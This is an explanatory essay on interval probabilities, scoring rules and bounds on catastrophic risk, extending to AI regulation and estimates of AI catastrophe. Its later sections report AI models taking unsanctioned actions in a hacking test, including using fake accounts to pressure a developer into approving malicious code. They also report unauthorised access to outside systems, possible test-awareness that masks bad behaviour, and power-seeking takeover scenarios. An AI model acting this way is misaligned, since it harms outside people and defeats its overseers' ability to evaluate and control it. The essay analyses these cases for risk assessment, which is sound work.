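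A long record can test narrower bounds, but a ceiling can fail the test only by being too low. If the engineer had given the same ceiling to 100 unrelated dams and 15 of them failed, the ceilings would almost certainly be too low, because a result that bad would have a probability of less than one in a thousand if they were right. If none failed, the ceilings might be far too high, but "at most 5%" would still be true of every dam. An engineer who wanted a perfect record could raise every ceiling, so a useful score has to reward narrowness as well.

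Seidenfeld and colleagues try this with a version of the Brier score that scores the more favourable end of the interval, the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't. The interval from 0 to 1 would then always get a penalty of zero, so they add the interval's width. The table shows the result for three forecasts centred on 50%, and for a milder version that adds only a quarter of the width. Each penalty is the same whether or not the event happens.

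| Forecast | Penalty with full width added | Penalty with a quarter of the width added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 0% to 100% | 1 | 0.25 |

If the scoring rule adds an interval's full width as a penalty, everyone scores best by reporting exactly 50%, even people who have no idea what the probability is. If it adds only a quarter of the width, everyone scores better by reporting 25% to 75%, including people who believe the probability is exactly 50%. Changing the size of the penalty changes which forecast scores best, but it can't make each of the three forecasts the best report for the people who believe it.

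### The impossibility result

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, single-number score is strictly proper for intervals. Schoenfield (2017) gives a short argument for why in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*. Any forecast of one event has two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. As a point forecast moves from 0 to 1, the first penalty falls continuously from its highest value to its lowest. So for any interval, some point forecast has the same penalty as the interval if the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, that point forecast's penalty can be lower than the interval's, equal to it, or higher.

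- If the interval's penalty is higher, the point forecast is never worse and sometimes better. People who believe the interval have no reason to report it.
- If the interval's penalty is lower, people who believe the point forecast do better by reporting the interval.
- If the penalties are equal, the two forecasts are interchangeable, and the score gives nobody a reason to choose the honest one.

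The result assumes that a small change in a forecast changes its penalty only slightly, and that forecasters reject any report that has a higher penalty than another in every outcome. It also assumes that forecasters with point probabilities minimise their expected penalty. It does not depend on which rule forecasters with intervals use to choose a report.

Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up a single score for the whole interval. They assume the forecaster follows Γ-maximin, which judges each report by its worst expected penalty. To learn the lower end of the interval, they ask for a number x and set a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. The extra 1 makes the penalty larger when the event doesn't happen, so the worst case is always the lowest probability the forecaster allows. As with the ordinary Brier score, the forecaster then minimizes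 the expected penalty by reporting that probability. A mirror-image rule finds the upper end.

Adding the two penalties brings the problem back. Whatever happened, a forecaster who believes the interval from 0 to 1 would receive a total penalty of 2 for reporting it and 1.5 for reporting exactly 50%. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank forecasts by the first penalty and use the second only to break ties. This ranking is strictly proper, but an employer could not use it to set a forecaster's pay, because no sum of money could make the smallest improvement at one end of the interval worth more than any loss at the other.

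### Whether accuracy can justify an interval

Schoenfield is more interested in belief than in payment. She imagines a coin about which we know only that its chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Many defenders of imprecise probability think this evidence *requires* us to adopt the whole interval as our belief. Schoenfield asks whether a concern for accuracy could explain this requirement.

She assumes that for any coherent belief, whether a point or an interval, no other belief is at least as accurate in every outcome and more accurate in some. This rules out the first two possibilities in the list above. Every interval for a yes-or-no question is then exactly as accurate as some point probability in every outcome, so someone who cares only about accuracy can't be required to choose the interval.

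Schoenfield argues that the coin is a problem even if the accuracy of an imprecise belief isn't measured with a single number, as long as the measure depends only on the outcome and on the person's confidence in heads and in tails. Someone with the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 for heads has the same interval for tails, so the belief is equally accurate however the coin lands. If it were more accurate than a 50% belief after heads, it would be more accurate after tails too, so the 50% belief would be less accurate either way.

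A 50% belief is also never more accurate than the interval, so accuracy can't require a 50% belief even about a coin known to be fair. Schoenfield thinks people who base all rational requirements on accuracy should avoid this result by denying that intervals are permissible in such cases. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the impossibility theorem in *Scoring imprecise credences* to argue that nobody can consistently combine an accuracy-based account of rationality with imprecise beliefs.

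A defender of intervals can accept the reasoning but reject accuracy as the only standard. The fair coin and the mysterious one call for very different reactions to a run of heads, and a score based on a single toss can't measure that difference. The tie may therefore have more to do with the score than with the beliefs. The argument also doesn't apply to people who say "at most 5%" only as a partial report of their beliefs.

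### New ways to elicit an honest interval

Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary Brier score but have the forecaster list every point forecast they would consider acceptable under it. If the forecaster follows E-admissibility, which permits any forecast that is best under at least one distribution in their credal set, the list is exactly that set. Under maximality, the list also includes forecasts that fall in any gaps in the set. For example, if the set consists of two experts' probabilities, the list also includes every value between them.

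The method fails under Γ-maximin because the list contains only one number. For the Brier score, that number is 50% if the interval includes it, and otherwise the end of the interval nearest to 50%. A cautious forecaster whose interval runs from 0 to 5% would therefore report exactly 5%, as would someone who believed the probability was 5%. Even under the other two rules, the score gives the forecaster no reason to list every acceptable forecast, because any one of them is as good for the forecaster as another.

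Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, do provide an incentive to report an interval truthfully. The decision-maker who uses the forecast pays the forecaster a share of whatever the resulting decision earns. Announcing in advance how the interval will be turned into a decision would remove the incentive. If the decision-maker always used the midpoint, for example, the forecaster could report the midpoint alone and earn the same. So the decision-maker announces only that they will draw the weights for the two ends at random after seeing the forecast.

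Suppose the forecaster's interval for rain is 50% to 70%, and the Brier score measures the decision-maker's losses. If the draw puts three-quarters of the weight on the lower end, the decision-maker acts on 55%. A forecaster who applies the same weights to their own beliefs also arrives at 55%, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Reporting exactly 60% would raise the expected penalty by 0.05² = 0.0025. The scheme is strictly proper because only the honest interval minimizes the expected penalty for every possible draw.

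The main drawback is that forecasters have to adopt the decision-maker's weights. For each draw, they reason as if they had a point probability. A forecaster who instead kept judging reports by their own worst case would do best to report exactly 50%. The proof also covers only fixed weights, which excludes decision-makers who follow Γ-maximin. And payments differ only when forecasts lead to different decisions. If someone only has to choose whether to carry an umbrella, forecasts of 60% and 70% may lead to the same choice and so earn the same payment.

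### Licences that AI companies bet on

A regulator who wants honest information from an AI company has a similar problem, because the company knows much more about its model than the regulator does. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose that the company pay an entry fee and choose a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the company may earn, up to a cap, depending on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a company with an unacceptable model can't expect to recover the fee under any licence, while a company with an acceptable model can expect a profit under at least one.

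Their main theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if the unacceptable distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that every random mixture of unacceptable models is also unacceptable. The credal set here describes what the regulator forbids rather than what anyone believes, but the mathematics is the same. In Walley's terms, every licence on the menu has an upper prevision no higher than the fee.

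Suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 70 on each of two tests. Model A scores 95 and 60, and model B scores 60 and 95, so both fail. A company that sends each query to A or B at random would average 77.5 on both tests and pass without improving either model. Its expected earnings under any licence are the average of what A and B would earn. If neither A nor B would earn enough on average to cover the licence fee, the mixture wouldn't either, so the regulator can't exclude both models without also excluding a service that meets its requirements.

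Checklists usually have this flaw. The regulator can either treat all such mixtures as unacceptable, which keeps out some companies that meet the rules, or replace the checklist with a threshold on a weighted average.

When the threshold is on an average, the company can bet one test at a time. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy above 90%, and the company chooses a bet that multiplies its permitted earnings by 1.05 after each correct answer and by 0.55 after each mistake. At exactly 90% accuracy, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the company can expect only its fee back. At 95% accuracy, the expected multiplier is 1.025, and after 100 independent tests the expected earnings are almost twelve times the fee, before the cap applies. At 85% accuracy, they are about 8% of the fee.

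Singh and colleagues also tested licences on a standard set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the species. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. A model trained to cope with this reached the cap, while an ordinary model that often relied on the backgrounds never recovered the fee.

The scheme works through incentives and doesn't physically stop anyone from deploying a model. It assumes that companies know how their models will perform and enter only if they expect to profit from the licence. A company that also valued something the licence doesn't control, such as a lead over its competitors, might enter at a loss. The theorem covers only test results, so it doesn't protect against a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

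### How much accuracy rounding loses

The best evidence for point probabilities comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

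Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. The table shows how much this increased the penalty on average. "Superforecasters" are forecasters who finished in the top 2% in a tournament year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
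|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, from 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two of equal width | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Coarse categories clearly discard information, and the best forecasters lose the most. The largest percentage losses overstate the effect, because superforecasters had very low penalties to begin with and a few questions pull up the averages. Superforecasters' median loss was 10.2% with seven equal categories and 141.7% with two.

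The two versions with seven categories differ mainly near the ends of the scale. The official guidelines have narrow categories for probabilities of 5% or less and 95% or more, whereas the lowest equal category runs from 0 to 14%. For superforecasters, the narrow categories reduce the average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. A few well-placed categories therefore preserve most of the information. The original forecasts were also fairly coarse, as about three-quarters were multiples of 5%.

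The study measures what happens when someone has a number and reports something vaguer. It doesn't show that people without a number would gain by inventing one. Friedman and colleagues also replace each range with its midpoint, which they justify by treating every probability in the range as equally likely. A person whose credal set is the whole range has not accepted that assumption.

### Rare and distant events

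Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that the data cannot cover forecasts over several years. When superforecasters gave a probability below 14% or above 86%, rounding to the middle of the category raised their penalty by a median of 32%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts lowered the median penalty by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under a score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Typical forecasters seem to have been overconfident at the extremes, so rounding their forecasts helped. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but these figures support that only for the best forecasters.

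For a catastrophe, the difference between a probability of one in 100 and one in 1,000 may decide whether a precaution is worth taking, but it barely changes the Brier score. If the correct probability is one in 1,000, a forecaster who says one in 100 expects an extra penalty of only 0.009², or about 0.00008. A small number of outcomes also does little to show which probability is right. Among 380 independent questions, about four events would happen if each had a 1% chance, and probably none would if each had a 0.1% chance.

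Forecasters of distant events also lack the feedback that tournament participants received. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament on threats to humanity, and in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters can achieve only so much with rare or unprecedented events. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm their views as the outcome became less likely to embarrass them. The rounding study therefore gives people with a proven record on similar questions a good reason to report their unrounded number, but it provides little evidence that the difference between 2% and 3% is meaningful in a forecast of extinction.

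### How readers understand ranges and bounds

A bound can also lose information when someone reads it, as vague words can. Friedman and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

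People also confuse confidence with probability. Confidence is meant to describe how good the basis for a judgement is, so most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Friedman and colleagues found that many foreign policy analysts use confidence and probability interchangeably. When an official US report in 2017 expressed "high confidence" that Russia's president had interfered in the 2016 election, readers could not tell whether that meant a probability nearer 70% or 90%.

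Numerical ranges avoid the ambiguity of words, but it is less clear how readers interpret them. EFSA's 2019 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes communicating uncertainty to non-scientists as under-researched and the existing literature as equivocal. EFSA commissioned focus groups in 2016 and ran a multilingual survey in 2017 to find out what its audiences understood and preferred. The guidance warns that both studies had flaws in design and execution, and it bases some of its advice on judgement.

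It is not known whether readers keep both ends of a range in mind. The warehouse owner in the earlier example should buy the full barrier if the chance of a flood is above 3%. If she reads "1% to 10%" but remembers only the 10%, she will buy it, and if she remembers only the 1%, she won't. Either way, she will think the hydrologist's report settled the matter, when it left her choice open. "At most 10%" makes this mistake easier because it gives her only one number to remember. The effect on trust is also uncertain, since she might take a range as a sign of honesty or as a sign that the hydrologist doesn't know the subject. The guidance calls for experiments on whether people understand such statements and whether different formats lead to different decisions. It recommends including officials who manage risks, because the way an assessor expresses uncertainty may change what those officials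 conclude.

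## What bounds on AI catastrophe can be derived

Deriving a bound on the probability of AI catastrophe is similar to a task physicists faced in 1999, when newspapers asked whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The physicists had no record of such disasters to count, so they tried to bound the risk with indirect evidence.

### The collider debate

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and two groups also used astronomical evidence to put an upper bound on the risk. Busza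 and colleagues used the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Dar and colleagues used the fact that stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the resulting bounds by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
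|---|---|---|
| Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Observed stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

The two bounds from the Moon differ by a factor of half a million because they depend on different assumptions about how strangelets would form, move and interact with matter.

Kent stresses that these figures are all bounds, not estimates. Each is a value above which the risk should have produced something we would have seen but haven't. The evidence fits equally well with a risk of exactly zero, which current physics implies. To decide whether a bound is reassuring by itself, Kent asks whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk equalled the bound. He thinks nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ fails his test.

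Álvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent uses the resulting figure, 120 deaths, only to test whether the bound is enough without the theoretical arguments. The complaint would be fair if he were presenting the figure as a prediction. A bound that fails this test may still form part of a stronger case.

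Dar and colleagues had also written that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run, the total is 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1. Their bound therefore does not rule out that the Earth would certainly be destroyed in that time.

Busza and colleagues originally said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. In a note added in 2015, Kent suggests how the mistake arose. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be at most e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival seems to be overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon's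 chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is unsurprising at a risk of 1 in 10,000. The bounds would be about three times as high if they excluded only risks that would have given the Moon less than a 5% chance of surviving.

AI has no natural record comparable to the Moon's, so the closest evidence is a short record of use. By late 2026, people had used AI chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe. Even if each year had carried the same risk, the formula for the pump that never failed would allow a probability of catastrophe of up to 1/5 in the fifth year. The years also differ, since each brings more capable systems.

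### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety report that puts a risk at one in a billion does so on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

The second term usually matters more when the computed risk is tiny. If the computed risk is 10⁻⁹ and there is a 0.001 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, the result depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

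| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0.001, the value Ord and colleagues use | just over 10⁻⁶ |
| At most 0.01 | at most about 10⁻⁵ |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | at most about 10⁻³ |

With a ceiling of 0.01, the upper bound is 10,000 times the computed risk. Better calculations of the same kind would barely lower the bound, which would still be about 10⁻⁵ even if the computed risk fell to 10⁻¹⁵.

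Nobody knows exactly how often scientific arguments fail, but Ord and colleagues collect some evidence. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a floor on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers escape retraction. The argument in Dar and colleagues' paper takes about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, far higher than the risk calculated in the paper.

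The collider arguments had a gap that the experts who approved the collider missed. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us even in a universe where such disasters are common. They corrected for this by using evidence about when planets form, and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The same problem affects any argument that treats humanity's survival so far as evidence about extinction from AI.

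Ord and colleagues argue that when the computed risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate of 99%. Most estimates of AI catastrophe lie between these extremes, where doubt widens the range in both directions. For example, suppose an argument gives a 5% risk and has a 20% chance of being flawed, and nobody can say what the risk would be if it is flawed. The overall probability is then between 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 24%.

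A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce this doubt. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, Giddings and Mangano offered three arguments against danger from black holes, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. If two arguments each have a 0.001 chance of a flaw and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If nobody knows how the flaws are related, the upper bound on that chance is 0.001. Kent warns that independence was doubtful for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, because the evidence from the Moon and the stars relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments.

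### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to break AI catastrophe into steps. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

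Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last two columns show each figure lowered and raised by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
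| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

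Small changes at each step thus make the upper figure about eight times the lower one. The choice of 0.1 is arbitrary, and a change of 0.2 would give a range from 0.4% to 26%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave a range from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, which is a lower bound with no upper bound. It overlaps with the top of the range in the table. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in 2026 might set the first two steps close to 1. Carlsmith's other four figures would then give 9.9%, and lowering or raising all four by 0.1 would give a range from 4.2% to 18.8%.

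The lower figure, 1.6%, is also easy to dispute, because it holds only for people who accept all six floors. Someone who thinks safe systems may be no harder to build than unsafe ones could set the floor for the third step at zero, which would make the floor for the whole argument zero too.

The upper figure of 12.7% caps only the probability that all six steps happen, and a catastrophe could happen even if some of them don't. Carlsmith points out that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. Systems that lack some of the three abilities might also seek power. He therefore calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and adds "a percentage point or two" for these other routes. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and those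 in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power.

A ceiling on the total needs a residual term for everything else. Write p for the probability of the six-step route, and r for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 if that route does not happen. The total is

p + (1 − p)r.

If p is at most 12.7% and r is at most 5%, the total is at most about 17%. If r is at most 1%, the total is at most 13.5%. If nobody can limit r, the total could be as high as 100%, however carefully someone has worked out the six steps. The residual, r, is the hardest part to judge because it includes routes that nobody has thought of.

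### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, work from the other direction. They begin with the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and ask what could save us. Vredenburgh, in a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, lists their four answers:

- Technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Society bans the dangerous kinds of AI.
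- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- Safety measures work perfectly, even against systems with dangerous goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four answers fail. Safety engineers call this a Swiss cheese model, because an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. If each answer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each chance is between 30% and 70%, the probability of destruction is between 0.8% and 24%.

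Grossi (2025) replies in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should arrive at a higher probability than one might first suggest, because of how the layers are related. The result depends on what that person treats as equally likely. Even odds at each of the four layers give 6.25%. Treating the five possible outcomes as equally likely, four in which something saves us and one in which nothing does, gives 20%. If each layer, considered by itself, has a 50% chance of failing, and nothing is known about how the failures are related, the probability that all four fail could be anything from 0 to 50%.

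Grossi also argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate: *option uncertainty*, about what our choices would lead to, and *state-space uncertainty*, about which possibilities exist. State-space uncertainty is why Carlsmith's argument needs a residual term. In the survival model, though, omissions can make the calculated risk too high, if there is a fifth means of survival that nobody has listed, or too low, if a listed one would fail to protect us.

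Vredenburgh argues that the listed ones can fail in this way. In the model, each of them is enough to end the danger, which makes sense if the danger is a sudden act by a powerful system. But AI might instead gradually weaken economic, political and military systems until a shock brings them down, much as banks slowly lost resilience before the financial crisis. Technical limits on the most powerful systems wouldn't prevent this, since weaker ones could do the damage. She also wants to count as a catastrophe a future in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing, which Cappelen and colleagues leave out. An upper bound on the probability of their narrower event would not apply to her broader one.

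So neither model gives an upper or lower bound on the probability of AI catastrophe without further judgements. The survival model is still a useful check on Carlsmith's, because using it requires optimists to give probabilities too. Someone who thinks the risk is below 1% should be able to say which of the four answers makes it so low.

### What tests without an incident can bound

Tests of AI systems may offer firmer evidence than such judgements. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious incident, the formula used for the pump gives an upper probability of about 1 in 1,000 for an incident on the next task, provided that task is like the tests.

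Some real tasks will differ from those tested. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cautions that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. If 1% of real tasks are unlike any of the tests, and the chance of an incident on those tasks has no known bound, the upper bound for a randomly chosen task rises from 0.1% to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. This calculation has the same form as the one for flawed arguments.

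The number of tasks also matters. A model in wide use may handle a million tasks in a short time, and a million ceilings of 1 in 1,000 add up to far more than 1. To cap the probability of any incident at 1% using the sum rule, each task would need a ceiling of 1 in 100 million, which would take about 100 million clean tests to support.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves badly only when it doesn't recognise a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time. If it recognised 990 of the 1,000 tests, only the other ten would count, and the upper probability of an incident on a task it takes to be real would be 1 in 11. If it recognised all of them, there would be no bound. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, as with the safety-critical software whose tests might all be dependent on one another.

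Recent tests have included incidents. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, so nine in 43 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of such actions in ordinary use.

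Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Clean results from newer models lower the upper bound on bad behaviour in use if training is the reason, but may not lower it if awareness is.

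A record can also appear incident-free because nobody found the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The company later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the second search works, but four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses incidents.

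In those four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. A model might act more recklessly in what it takes to be a simulation than in ordinary use, so test results can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it.

### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Companies combine such tests with other evidence to make broader claims about safety. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at greater length that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

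The case rests on eight claims, some of which correspond to terms in the calculations above. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". A third is that Anthropic's list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient, which amounts to claiming that the residual term is small.

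Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" judgement with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It rates each line's conclusion about hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong. Together the four lines can justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But if one kind of misalignment could escape all four, together they may be little better than the best single line. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

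Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in October for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

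The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while the company was checking their text.

Their doubt about detection matters more for a bound than for a best guess. To use illustrative numbers, a reader might begin with a 10% probability that a model is dangerously misaligned and think that a safe model would pass Anthropic's assessment 90% of the time.

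| Chance that a dangerous model would also pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| Unknown, from 0 to 100% | 0 to 11% |

A pass is very reassuring if the assessment catches nearly all dangerous models. If nobody can say how many it catches, a pass does not lower the reader's upper bound, which ends slightly above the initial 10%. The reader may still think that the model is probably safe, as METR's reviewers did.

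Limited capability could provide an upper bound on the risk instead, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one whatever its goals are. This bound holds only while the model's capabilities remain limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

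Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even a few months ahead. There are no settled methods for measuring whether models would try to undermine human control, and training may only teach them to do well on the tests that companies report.

Even a sound bound on one company's current models would cover only a small part of the event that Carlsmith tried to estimate. If five companies each released four more generations of models, and each release had at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the sum rule would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at no more than 20%. So far, assessors have examined only models that already exist, and most of the releases before 2070 are still to come.

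## Whether to report AI catastrophe estimates as bounds

Nobody has derived a firm bound on the total probability of AI catastrophe, so most published figures are personal judgements. People usually give a single number, known informally as *p(doom)*, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that one number is not enough. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

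The two answers need not add up to 100%, and any remainder represents ignorance. The idea comes from Dempster and Shafer's theory of belief functions.

### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn illustrates the theory with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. One-sixth of the weight of evidence therefore supports a star, two-sixths supports a blank, and the remaining three-sixths doesn't favour either.

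*Belief* in an outcome is the weight of evidence that supports it, and *plausibility* is the weight that does not contradict it. Belief in a star is 1/6. The plausibility of a star is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars. Plausibility always equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite outcome, just as an upper probability equals 1 minus the lower probability of the opposite event.

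For AI risk, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet [C, N, I]: support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I. Point probabilities and one-sided bounds can both take this form:

- exactly 5%: [0.05, 0.95, 0]
- at least 5%: [0.05, 0, 0.95]
- at most 5%: [0, 0.95, 0.05].

An expert who says "5%" might mean either of the first two, and Lohn's extra questions would show which.

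A forecast about AI has no sides to count, so the weights must come from judgements about the evidence. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation justifies a belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the other 0.2 is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. An analyst can discount an expert in the same way. If the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the expert's triplet of [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

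### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and expert B is 20% confident. *Dempster's rule* combines their estimates by multiplying each of A's weights by each of B's.

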